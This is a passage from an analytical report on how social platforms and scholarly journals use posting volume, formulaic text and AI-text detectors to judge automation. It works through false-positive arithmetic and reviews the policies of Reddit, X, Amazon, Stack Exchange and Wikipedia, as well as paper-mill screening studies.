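The paper also reports a contrary result. When it grouped posts by topic, groups dominated by irregular posters scored 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness, and groups dominated by regular posters scored 4.1. It treats this as independent support for the timing measure, but a language model gave the naturalness scores, and the paper did not check them against other raters.

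Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, looked for coordinated puppet accounts in a larger Moltbook dataset. They used four signals, which they call independent: unusual traffic, bursts of activity, duplicate text and synchronised posting. They flagged 66.1% of the agents on at least one signal.

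A single habit, such as resending the same comment several times in quick succession, could trigger both the burst signal and the duplicate-text signal. Checking whether the signals are independent would require a list of known puppets, so that the signals could be compared separately among puppets and among other agents.

### Speed or templates on Pump.fun

Volume and sameness can also appear in different accounts. Pump.fun is a website where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency token in seconds. Long and Huang studied 996,834 tokens launched from 50,895 wallets (accounts) with at least 15 launches each. They used a clustering algorithm to group the wallets by launch speed, the share of descriptions left empty, the share with stock promotional phrases, and how varied the descriptions were.

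| Group | Wallets | Median launches per active day | Median share of launches with stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-velocity launchers | 9,725 | 29.0 | 0% |
| Template-content creators | 4,766 | 11.5 | 80% |
| Passive launchers | 15,985 | 4.2 | 0% |
| Organic-style creators | 20,419 | 3.3 | 25% |

The typical high-velocity launcher used no stock phrases, while the typical organic-style creator used some. Long and Huang suggest that fast launchers may keep their text simple to save time. A moderator who required both speed and stock phrases before flagging an account would miss most fast launchers.

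The groups are separate partly because the algorithm used speed and stock phrases to form them, so it tended to split wallets that differed on those features. But speed and stock phrases do sometimes go together, as template-content creators were more than three times as fast as organic-style ones. Empty descriptions also count as having no stock phrases, even though they are identical to one another. A different measure of sameness might have flagged many of the fast launchers.

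Long and Huang say their groups describe how wallets behave, not whether the wallets are automated or who runs them. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the groups without knowing which wallets are automated. The study still shows why a moderator should not assume that an automated account will have both signals.

### Testing prolific people more often

High volume can also create a sameness flag, because each additional text gives a detector another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and its errors are independent. A human author with n texts then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one false flag, which is 9.6% for 10 texts and 63% for 100.

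If an editor investigates everyone with at least one flagged text, that will include most innocent authors with 100 papers. Having a flag then largely reflects having written a lot, so adding it to a high paper count mostly counts volume twice.

Having at least one flagged text is weaker evidence of automation when an author has many texts. Suppose the detector catches half of all machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If an author has only one text, a flag on it has a likelihood ratio of 50. Among authors with 100 texts, nearly everyone who always uses a model will have at least one flag, but so will 63% of those who never do, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6.

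An editor could instead act only when the detector flags at least 20% of an author's texts:

| Texts tested | Human authors caught by "any flag" | Human authors caught by "at least 20%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | almost none |

Under the 20% rule, human authors with more texts are less likely to be wrongly identified as using a model. The rule still catches nearly everyone with 10 or 100 texts who always uses a model, because about half of their texts will be flagged. It will usually miss someone who has a model write one text in 20.

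Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. At the 0.02% rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, only 2% of human authors with 100 texts would have at least one text falsely flagged. But if the same rate held for the newsletter editor's 2,000 items, she would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

The independence assumption was roughly correct in a study by Isley and colleagues of applicants with about five essays each. GPTZero, at its loosest setting, wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. If those errors were independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged, and 6.4% did. If the detector had flagged either all of an applicant's essays or none, the figure would have been 1.4%.

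### When a style triggers the detector every time

The 20% rule fails if a detector keeps making the same mistake about the same person. Suppose 1% of human authors write in a style that always triggers the detector, and it never flags anyone else who writes without a model. The false positive rate per text is still 1%, but all 100 of each such author's 100 texts will be flagged, so the 20% rule will wrongly flag every one of these authors.

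Suppose 2% of 100,000 authors always use a model. If the editor tests one text from each author, the detector flags 1,000 of the model users and 980 of the humans, so 51% of flags are right. If the editor tests 100 texts from each and applies the 20% rule, the rule catches essentially all 2,000 model users and the same 980 humans, so 67% of flags are right. Testing another thousand texts from each would barely change that figure. But an editor who treated every flag as independent would multiply the odds of model use by 50 each time, and would soon feel certain that all 980 humans used a model.

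Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered on particular websites, and they suspect that site templates triggered the detector. The open Pangram detector also wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages, compared with 4.5% of English-only ones, so testing 100 pages of a bilingual site could easily produce more than 20 flags with no AI involved. An editor who writes every item in the same format may be more like such a site than like an applicant answering five different essay questions. Neither study followed individual authors over hundreds of texts.

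Several detectors can also share a mistake. In the 2023 TOEFL study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most three. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, which may have led all seven detectors to flag them.

In a test by Park and colleagues, one detector flagged every human-written manuscript. Even if that detector flagged every paper by a similar author, the flags would not be evidence of automation.

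### Flags out of how many?

The number of flagged texts means little without the number tested. At a false positive rate of 1% with independent errors, about one in 9,000 human authors would have at least three flags in 10 texts, but about one in 13 would have at least three in 100. Editors and moderators should therefore record how many texts they tested, including those that passed.

Running an AI detector on texts an author published before chatbots were available can show whether it flags the author's habitual style. If it flags 30 of 100 old texts and 32 of 100 new ones, the flags on the new texts are no evidence that the author has started using a model. The comparison works best when the old and new texts are of the same kind and similar length.

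If the flagged work still looks suspicious, the next step is to find evidence that does not depend on the finished wording. Schnell suggests looking at draft histories and notes, asking for a supervised writing sample, or questioning the author about the text. Rerunning a detector on a finished essay yields nothing new, whereas an examiner can base each question on the last answer. These checks can also go wrong, since drafts can be faked and a nervous author may answer badly. But a person whose ordinary style resembles a model's is not especially likely to lack drafts, so these checks should be less likely to repeat a detector's mistakes.

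## What do social platforms do with these signals?

Platforms seldom reveal how they weigh posting speed or repeated wording, but they announce what happens to accounts they suspect. Reddit and X ask some account owners to prove they are human, and also remove accounts in bulk. Amazon limits how many books a publisher can release in a day. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rely on volunteers to read and judge the text.

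### Reddit's labels and human checks

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "App" label for permitted bots and checks on suspicious accounts. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail to confirm that a person is behind them. Biometric Update gives posting speed as an example of what can trigger a check. Reddit promised that checks would be rare but announced no threshold, so people who post a lot cannot know what speed would trigger one.

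The labels have appeared on account profiles since 31 March. According to Help Net Security, Reddit notified accounts it had identified as apps and encouraged people to keep automated and personal posting in separate accounts. The label covers the whole account, so if the newsletter editor answered readers by hand from the account that runs her script, they would see "App" on her profile even though she had typed every answer. PPC Land (2026) describes a similar problem for a volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine tasks but writes all comments in a browser. Huffman acknowledged this grey area and indicated that Reddit would try to separate fully automated accounts from those a person meaningfully controls.

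Reddit is considering three ways to confirm that a person is present. The least demanding is a passkey, a login credential on a phone or computer that requires a physical action, such as a touch. A passkey shows that somebody was there, but one person could confirm 50 accounts. The second is World ID, a biometric service from Tools for Humanity, which is meant to show that each account belongs to a different individual without revealing a name. Reddit would use the third, government identity documents, only where the law requires them, and Huffman named Britain and Australia as examples.

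None of these methods shows who writes the posts. Huffman set no sitewide rule against AI-written text, which he called "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", and left each community to set its own. Help Net Security reports that Reddit plans to monitor AI-generated content across the site, while PPC Land reports that Huffman declined to address it sitewide. Both could be right if Reddit monitors such content without banning it. People can still paste in chatbot replies wherever the community allows them.

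Reddit also plans to use reports from ordinary users, including comments that call somebody a bot. PPC Land notes that people could abuse this to silence unpopular views, and that Huffman described no specific safeguard. Members of the public also often suspect an account because it posts a lot, as Elmas found in the Botometer logs. If Reddit has already flagged the account for speed, even an honest report made for that reason would lead Reddit to count the same evidence twice.

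PPC Land mentions no separate appeal for people who fail the check. One commenter on the announcement said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated. She said that videos of herself had not restored it and that she had found no human to appeal to.

#### Accounts removed before they post

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, a rate that PPC Land describes as long-standing. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that improved automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. Reddit says users saw 20% less spam than in the same quarter a year earlier.

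On these figures, Reddit removes four accounts for every spammy post or comment that the improved systems catch. The 25,000 may leave out spam that other systems or moderators remove, but Reddit also says it examines accounts at creation to stop suspicious ones before they can post. Those accounts have no posting rate or writing style to assess, so much of Reddit's enforcement probably relies on other evidence. The 100,000 daily removals are therefore little help in judging how well volume or uniform style works as a signal of automation.

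Reddit credits the increase in caught spam to better tools and says that the amount of spam has not risen meaningfully. To check this, outsiders would need to estimate how much spam Reddit misses and know how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

### X's removals

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that a human must be "tapping on the screen" and that X would probably suspend accounts that broke this rule. The rule applies to posting by software, whoever wrote the text, so a person can still tap a button to publish a chatbot's reply.

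X also restricted replies through its API that month. Programs on its ordinary developer plans may reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the account. X can enforce this limit without detecting automation, because it controls the API and can refuse the request. The limit therefore doesn't risk misclassifying fast typists as bots, but it also doesn't stop software that operates the website as a person would.

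#### The faulty filter in March

On 12 March PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a wave of suspensions on X for "inauthentic behaviors". Many suspended users said they had done little more than like, repost or scroll. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) describes similar complaints from Japan and elsewhere. Two days later Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them.

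Bier's figure is hard to interpret without the number of accounts affected. It would mean 100 people were still locked out if the filter flagged 10,000, and 10,000 if it flagged a million. A 12-hour bug may not explain all the complaints either, since PiunikaWeb had described them building up over several days.

Some of the people who complained about being suspended said they kept private accounts with little activity, so a high posting rate is unlikely to explain their suspensions. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer had a similar problem with dormant accounts.

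X accepts appeals, but users told PiunikaWeb that rejections came almost instantly and gave only vague reasons. Rejections that fast suggest that software made the decisions, which would be hard to reconcile with the European Union's rule that platforms must not leave complaints to software alone. Some users also received emails saying that X had restored their accounts when it had not. In a later article, PiunikaWeb (2026) describes someone whose account, with 249,000 followers, had been locked for more than four months, since before the March bug.

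#### The April purge

A second wave began around 3 April and peaked two days later. People noticed that their follower counts had dropped and familiar accounts had vanished. According to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), Bier said X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute and that the number was rising.

At that pace X would suspend about 300,000 accounts a day. Roboin's *[April 2026] A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026) reports that X had told the British Parliament it suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, which is roughly 1,500 a minute, or seven times the April figure. The two numbers probably count different things, since Bier was talking about bots that reply to other people's posts, while the 2024 total may include many accounts that X stopped soon after they signed up. Without definitions, nobody outside X can tell whether enforcement rose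 or fell.

In the same month, Bier also said that no tool separates bots from people at scale. This is consistent with the purge if X is removing only the most obvious bots. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 are automated, and it suspends only accounts that repeatedly post two long replies within a thousandth of a second. It might catch 200 bots and almost no humans, leaving 1,800 bots on the platform.

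X may instead use a looser rule and accept more mistakes. If 1% of suspensions at the April pace were wrong, that would be about 3,000 people a day. The published count is compatible with either policy, so outsiders would need the results of a hand check on a random sample of accounts to tell which one X uses.

#### The chatbot sweep in July

The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported the next large sweep on 25 July. Bier said that X offered "an authentic pulse on humanity" and objected to people using AI "to programmatically engage with users". The target was therefore accounts that used a model to write replies and software to post them. Accounts that did only one of these would fall outside Bier's description.

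The sweep of 42,000 accounts was small by X's standards. At its April pace, X would have suspended that many in under three and a half hours. Bier disclosed more than usual about the sweep, posting updates for 24 hours on the types of spam X was finding and how spammers responded. According to Search Engine Journal, some spammers were using Grok, the chatbot available on X, to post replies automatically. The updates did not include a measured error rate.

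#### The liveness check in October

X's newest response gives owners of suspected accounts a chance to keep them. The company says it may request a check when its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify whether the activity is posting, reading or following, or how much of it counts as unusual. People can pass with a selfie video or a face or fingerprint scan, and Hutchinson reports that X will soon also let them pass by waving a hand at the camera.

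A check of this kind reduces the harm from false flags. In the earlier example, a rule wrongly flagged 2,940 humans. If X suspended them all, each would have to appeal. If X instead asked them to wave at a camera, and 2% refused or had no working camera, about 59 would lose access.

The owners of automated accounts can pass the check too, however. Here is how the earlier example accounts would fare under each rule:

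| Account | Reddit's rules | X's tapping rule | X's liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter editor's script | Allowed with an "App" label | Breaks it | Passes |
| Man who pastes in chatbot replies | Allowed where the community permits AI text | Follows it | Passes |
| Bakery's AI agent | "App" label, where the community permits AI text | Breaks it | Passes |
| Typists posing as a retired nurse | Would pass a human check | Follows it | Passes |

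Read literally, the tapping rule excludes the editor and the bakery, who are both accountable for what they publish, but allows the invented nurse, the only account with nobody to complain to. Other rules could still catch the nurse, since X bans fake identities that deceive people. X might also exempt the editor if she used a scheduling tool it had authorised. But a platform that cares about accountability has to check for it separately.

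### Amazon's cap on new titles

Amazon chose a rate limit, a cap on how much any account or author may submit in a given period, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In September 2023 it told users of Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, that it was lowering the number of new titles they could create. The Guardian reported that the new limit was three a day. Worries about AI-generated books had been growing, but Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers and described the change as protection against abuse.

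The limit doesn't test any of the three claims about automation. A publisher who uses a model to write three books a day complies with it, while one who uploads four human-written novels from the 1990s in a day does not. Because exceeding the limit only means having to wait, it cannot misidentify a person as a machine.

The limit of three titles a day is also generous, since it allows 1,095 a year, far more than any novelist writes unaided. Small presses and authors with large backlists are the most likely to reach it honestly. A press moving 40 old books to Kindle would need 14 days.

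Amazon said that its new publishing limit would affect very few publishers, and that it would notify them and let them ask for an exception. This is a more useful remedy than an appeal against a bot flag, because publishers only have to explain why they have so many books, not prove that they wrote them. Amazon did not say what the earlier limit was or how it would decide on exceptions. Outsiders cannot judge how many books the new limit kept out without knowing how many publishers reached the old and new limits.

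Amazon has a separate disclosure rule for AI-written text. Publishers must tell Amazon if a tool created the text, images or translation, even if they then edited it heavily. They don't have to disclose a tool that only edited or checked their own work, which Amazon calls AI-assisted. In its usual sense, that term can also cover having a model write a first draft. An author who publishes slowly could therefore have to disclose AI use without ever coming near the cap.

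### The dispute at Stack Exchange

Elected volunteers moderate the sites in the Stack Exchange network, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The moderators said that the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. Moderators then began to suspend users whose answers they believed came from ChatGPT.

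In late May 2023 the company behind the Stack Exchange network told moderators to stop treating guesses based on a user's writing style or behaviour as evidence of AI use. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community, wrote that moderators were not identifying AI-generated answers properly and that the risk of false positives was very high. He also suspected that their methods had been biased for or against people from particular countries, and that wrongful suspensions were driving away legitimate contributors. The company said the new standard of evidence would have ruled out most of the suspensions so far.

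Many moderators went on strike on 5 June, objecting that the new standard made it almost impossible to enforce the sites' bans and that the company had given them stricter instructions in private than it described in public. They knew the weaknesses of AI-text detectors and denied that they had simply trusted them. A moderator could compare an answer with the user's earlier ones, look at how quickly answers arrived and check whether they were correct.

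The company argued that moderators were suspending too many people, and it published data to support this, including an estimate of how much ChatGPT text was still arriving. It based the estimate on the drafts that the site saves while people type. Someone who types an answer into the box usually leaves drafts behind, while someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few or none. But careful people also write long answers in another program and paste them in, and a chatbot user can retype or edit the reply. Both the draft measure and the moderators' judgements needed testing on answers of known origin.

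Neither side had such a test. Beaudette objected that the company could not validate the moderators' indicators, which does not show that they were wrong. The moderators could point to obvious cases, but could not tell from them how often a less obvious suspension was a mistake. The company worried most about losing its most frequent answerers, who give a suspicious moderator the most chances to make a mistake.

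The moderators' strike ended in August 2023, after they and the company had negotiated which indicators moderators could use. The dispute was over whether a model wrote the text, so a person who pasted in ChatGPT's answer by hand from a well-established account could still be suspended. Suspended users can reply to the moderators' message or contact the company.

### Wikipedia's rules on machine text

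Wikipedia has separate rules for each of the three claims. Volunteers generally need approval and a separate, clearly marked bot account to run editing software on the English-language site. Some of these bots make thousands of edits a day, and Wikipedia doesn't treat their volume as evidence of deceit.

Since March 2026 the English-language Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's basic corrections to their own writing if the model adds no content, and they may use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they can check the result.

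An older rule comes closer to testing whether anyone is responsible. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if a model evidently wrote it and no person reviewed it. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, such as an offer to expand the article, and references to books or papers that do not exist. These are much stronger evidence than a polished or repetitive style, because a person who writes like a model has no reason to include a chatbot's offer of help, and any editor can check whether a reference exists.

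Wikipedia's editors also maintain a long public list of signs of AI writing, from inflated claims of importance to overused words. They warn that people write this way too, since models learned from human text. The March 2026 guideline requires more than stylistic signs for sanctions, because some editors' writing resembles a model's. Administrators should consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the editor has done recently.

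Wikipedia administrators' decisions are far easier to examine than X's or Reddit's. The block log and most discussions are public, a blocked editor can ask another administrator to review the case, and anyone can challenge a deletion. An outsider could therefore sample blocks for AI use and read the reasons given. That would show which evidence administrators relied on, but not how often they were wrong, because everyone in a discussion can agree that a model wrote a page and still be mistaken.

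## How do journals use output counts and formulaic text?

Journal editors know more about an author than platform moderators know about an account, because a paper lists names, employers and co-authors. Editors mainly want to know whether the named people did the work and will take responsibility for it, and rarely care whether software submitted the paper. Output counts and formulaic text are indirect evidence about this, and journals, conferences and ranking companies now act on both.

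### Counting papers

The best-known threshold for authors is 72 papers in a calendar year. In *The scientists who publish a paper every five days* (2018), Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for people who had exceeded it in any year from 2000 to 2016, and called them hyperprolific. Ioannidis explained in Stanford Medicine's *Scientific publishing how much is too much* (2018) that the count covers only full papers, not editorials, letters or notes.

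The Publication Plan's *The prolific authors publishing an equivalent of one paper every five days* (2018) describes a search that found more than 9,000 people publishing at that rate. Of these, 86% were physicists, many in large international teams. Such teams often list every member on every paper, so a physicist can be an author of 100 papers in a year without having drafted any of them. The researchers excluded the physicists and people whose names the database could not reliably tell apart, which left 265 authors.

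About 1,000 people, or four in five of those outside physics, were excluded because of the problem of shared names. If a database merges four researchers called Wei Zhang who each publish 20 papers a year, it shows one author with 80. Anyone using a count as evidence therefore has to check first that it belongs to one person.

The 265 authors had ordinary explanations for their output. Some told Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack that they had access to extensive data or had reached the end of a large project, and others mentioned sharing generously or sleeping only a few hours a night. Papers with 10 to 100 authors were common on their CVs. *A survey of biomedical journals* adds that a statistician may contribute one part to many studies, and that senior researchers often sign papers from every project they oversee. Ioannidis and colleagues found no evidence that the 265 had done anything improper.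 Sixty-nine of them had passed the threshold in at least four different years, which fits a permanent role in a large group better than a sudden change in method.

A later update lowered the threshold to more than 60 papers a year, or about one every six days. The Publication Plan's *Rise in extremely productive authors sparks concern* (2024) reports that the update found 12,624 authors above that threshold in physics and 3,191 in other fields between 2000 and 2022. Nature's *Surge in number of ‘extremely productive’ authors concerns scientists* reports that their number grew up to fourfold in less than a decade, with the sharpest rises in Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Chatbots can't explain the growth, because the data end a month after ChatGPT's release.

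Language models could explain some of the growth since then. Kusumegi (2025) found that scientists who adopted them published more afterward. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) gives the increase as 30% to 80%, with the largest gains among researchers who were probably not native English speakers. Someone who signs 50 papers a year would pass the threshold of 72 with a 50% increase. A fixed threshold will therefore catch more AI-assisted authors, disproportionately those whom writing in English used to slow down.

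#### Clarivate's list

The data company Clarivate publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers. It can exclude people who publish unusually many papers for their field, a comparison that avoids penalizing physicists just for working in a field where high output is normal. In 2025 it excluded 2,400 people over integrity concerns, 432 of them for hyperprolific authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*. It excluded 500 people in 2022. The 2026 list has 6,802 people, according to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers*.

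Clarivate's head of research analysis gives responsibility as the reason in Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, saying that when somebody produces several papers a week for years, it is reasonable to wonder how involved they were in any of them. High output also distorts what the list is supposed to measure, because people who publish more collect more citations. Extremely productive authors made up 44% of the 10,000 most-cited scientists by raw citation counts in the update by Ioannidis and colleagues.

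Extremely high output is a good reason to withhold a distinction but a poor reason to allege misconduct, which *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* calls extremely difficult to prove. Most of the 432 excluded researchers were based in China, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). Many Chinese researchers share names, so an outside check on these exclusions should first confirm that each profile describes one person.

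### Letters to the editor

The counts of hyperprolific authors leave out letters, the kind of publication that is easiest to produce with a chatbot. A letter is short, needs no new data and rarely goes through peer review. But most biomedical journals publish letters as indexed items (Morley, Heidelbaugh and colleagues, 2025), so each one lengthens its author's publication list.

In summer 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd received a letter criticising their new paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter cited their earlier work for claims it did not support. The letter's last author, a physician in Qatar, published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, on 58 topics.

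Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, then searched the records of more than 730,000 letters published since 2005 for authors who ranked in the bottom 5% by number of letters from 2005 to 2022 and in the top 5% from 2023 to 2025. Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025) reports that nearly 8,000 people fitted this description. They made up 3% of active letter writers but contributed 22% of the letters, nearly 23,000 in all.

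That works out at about three letters each over almost three years, or more if members of the group often signed together. Most of them can't have written letters nearly as fast as the physician. The average author writes little more than one letter a year, so the top 5% is easy to reach, and some newcomers would have reached it without chatbots. The increase in newcomers with extreme output is more telling. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports a 376% rise in the number of authors who published at least ten letters in their first year. McGill University mentions one person who published 234 letters in 2024 after none the year before.

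All of this evidence comes from volume and dates. Chaccour and colleagues thought it would be too difficult to run a detector on the whole collection, so they tested letters by one suspected author, the Qatari physician. Pangram gave 81 of the physician's letters an average score of 80 out of 100 for likely AI use. The average was zero for 74 letters that another prolific writer, chosen at random, had published in the late 2000s, so frequent letter-writing alone did not trigger the detector for that writer. The physician had declared AI use in 13 of the 81 letters.

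The study supports a strong suspicion about the physician and a weaker one about the group, but this difference can disappear in retellings. *Pandora's Box*, a journal column, states that the prolific newcomers "had used programs such as ChatGPT", although Chaccour and colleagues only inferred this from the surge.

#### Asking for a quotation

*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and a detector flagged 21 of them. When the journal suspects AI text, its editor, Seth Leopold, now asks the author for a verifiable quotation from each cited source that supports the claim made. Authors who read their sources can easily provide these even if a model drafted the letter, but those who didn't must read them or withdraw. This request would probably have stopped the letter sent to Chaccour and Rudd.

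#### The halt at *Neurosurgical Review*

The journal *Neurosurgical Review*, published by Springer Nature, stopped accepting letters and commentaries in autumn 2024 and then began retracting ones it had already published. It retracted 129 papers between the start of 2025 and 10 February, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). Researchers at Saveetha University in Chennai, India, had written 87 of the retracted commentaries, including 35 by two people there.

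The halt was not an accusation against anyone, but it also shut out readers with genuine criticisms. In the retractions, the editor did accuse the authors, giving the same two reasons in identical wording each time. The articles had arrived within a short period, and their text showed strong signs of undisclosed language model use.

Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, one of the two researchers, objected that retraction is for fabricated data, plagiarism or harmful misinformation, and that failing to mention a chatbot is a procedural oversight. The journal required authors to disclose the use of a language model, but exempted copy-editing, so the retractions were justified under its rules only if a model had done more than copy-edit the text. Wording alone is poor evidence of that, because detectors also flag many texts that people wrote and a model only lightly polished. The burst of submissions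 is stronger evidence, since two people would struggle to write dozens of commentaries quickly without a model. But the editor gave no dates, no count for each author and no description of how the publisher had examined the text, so readers cannot assess either kind of evidence.

In 2026 the journal went beyond commentaries and retracted a systematic review and meta-analysis of robot-assisted surgery for bleeding in the brain. *Retraction Note* (2026) uses almost the same words as the earlier notices and records that both authors disagreed with the retraction, without giving their reasons.

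### Templates and paper mills

A paper mill has to produce many manuscripts cheaply, so it reuses text and designs. One early sign of this was the tortured phrase, an odd paraphrase of a standard term. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, and two colleagues drew attention to these phrases in 2021, with examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. The phrases likely come from software that swaps words for synonyms to get copied text past a plagiarism check.

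A tortured phrase, a garbled paraphrase of a standard term, is much better evidence than a uniform style. A researcher who works on artificial intelligence knows the field's name, even in a second language, and any reader can see the mistake without a detector. The phrase shows that somebody disguised a passage and that no competent author read the result. It does not show that a paper mill sold the paper, since a student can use the same paraphrasing software.

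#### One survey, hundreds of papers

Papers can also follow a template in their design. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans every two years, and free software lets researchers download the results straight into an analysis. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) identified 341 papers that used NHANES to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, such as depression. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

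The design is easy to mass-produce because an author can keep the analysis and change only the two variables. The 341 papers covered 169 factors and 138 conditions, which makes 23,322 possible pairs. If none of these pairs were related, about 1,170 would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. When Suchak and colleagues adjusted the results of the 28 papers on depression for the number of links tested, only 13 of the links remained significant.

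They also found authors using only part of the available data without saying why. Two papers linked the same inflammation index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. An author who tries several ranges of years is more likely to find one that gives a significant result.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, a rise of more than 16-fold, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Two honest teams can choose the same factor and condition by coincidence, but doubling the number of papers should produce only roughly four times as many pairs of matching papers.

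None of this shows who wrote the papers. Suchak and colleagues say they do not attribute any individual paper to a mill, and their search selected for a standard title, with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". They recommend that publishers reject more such papers before peer review, and offer standard wording that tells the author many of these studies come from paper mills. An honest author would receive this message even though nobody had checked whether their paper came from one.

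#### Rules at the point of entry

Journals can avoid that problem by setting the same conditions for all authors. The Journal of Global Health hopes its reporting guidelines for papers based on open datasets will deter paper mills, duplicate publication and misuse of statistics. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises concerns about genetic studies as well as NHANES papers, where the genetic studies link an exposure to a disease without explaining why one might cause the other. Suchak and colleagues also propose that data providers issue account numbers for authors to quote in their papers, so that editors can see who extracted the data.

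Conferences have begun to set similar conditions. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now treats all the papers one author submits in the same year as prior work. Papers on related topics must cite and discuss each other, or ICML may reject them without review. The rule targets what ICML calls "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors can still submit many distinct papers with little extra work, but they must point out near-copies to the reviewers.

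Applying these rules doesn't involve judging whether a paper came from a paper mill or a language model. A careful author can comply by justifying a choice of years or testing several factors together, whether or not a chatbot helped with the prose. A mill can also comply, but each paper then takes more work to produce.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tried to detect paper-mill templates directly in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*The BMJ*, 2026). They took 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database had tagged as paper-mill products and matched them with 2,202 papers they presumed genuine. They then trained the language model BERT to tell the two groups apart using only titles and abstracts. The model scores each sentence, and the average score determines whether the paper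 is flagged.

On 551 papers held back from training, the model was 91% accurate. It caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the genuine ones. On a second set of 6,194 papers, half of which specialists in image manipulation had identified as suspect, it again caught 87% of the suspect papers and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest. It also flagged 261,245, or 9.9%, of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The yearly share flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

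How many of those flags are right depends on how common mill papers are. Scancar and colleagues cite reports that mills account for anywhere from 2% to 46% of a journal's submissions, which gives an editor very different odds:

| Share of papers from mills | Flags that are right, if 4.4% of genuine papers are flagged | Flags that are right, if 0.9% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
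| 46% | 94% | 99% |

Scancar and colleagues chose the cautious figure in the middle row and warned that about 30% of flags would be wrong if paper mills produced 10% of cancer papers.

Even that may be too optimistic, because of how they chose the genuine papers. To avoid including undetected paper-mill products, they drew on four leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited work from Taiwan. Only 101 of the 2,202 papers came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 appeared in the four leading journals. A modest, honest study from a Chinese provincial hospital resembles none of these papers. The model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones, and nobody knows how much of the gap is due to paper mills and how much to a common way of writing abstracts.

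Scancar and colleagues would need a large set of honest Chinese papers to find out whether the model over-flags honest Chinese authors. They see no sign of systematic over-flagging, because 90% of the mill papers that the model missed had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But about half the papers in the tests were presumed genuine, and few of those were Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. About 90% of the missed mill papers would therefore be Chinese even if the model did not use nationality.

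A check on 873 other cancer papers, in which earlier researchers had found wrong genetic sequences or misidentified cell lines, provides better support. The model flagged 72% of them without any information about those errors. Honest laboratories make such mistakes too, so the check is stronger evidence that the flag is associated with real problems than that it identifies paper-mill work.

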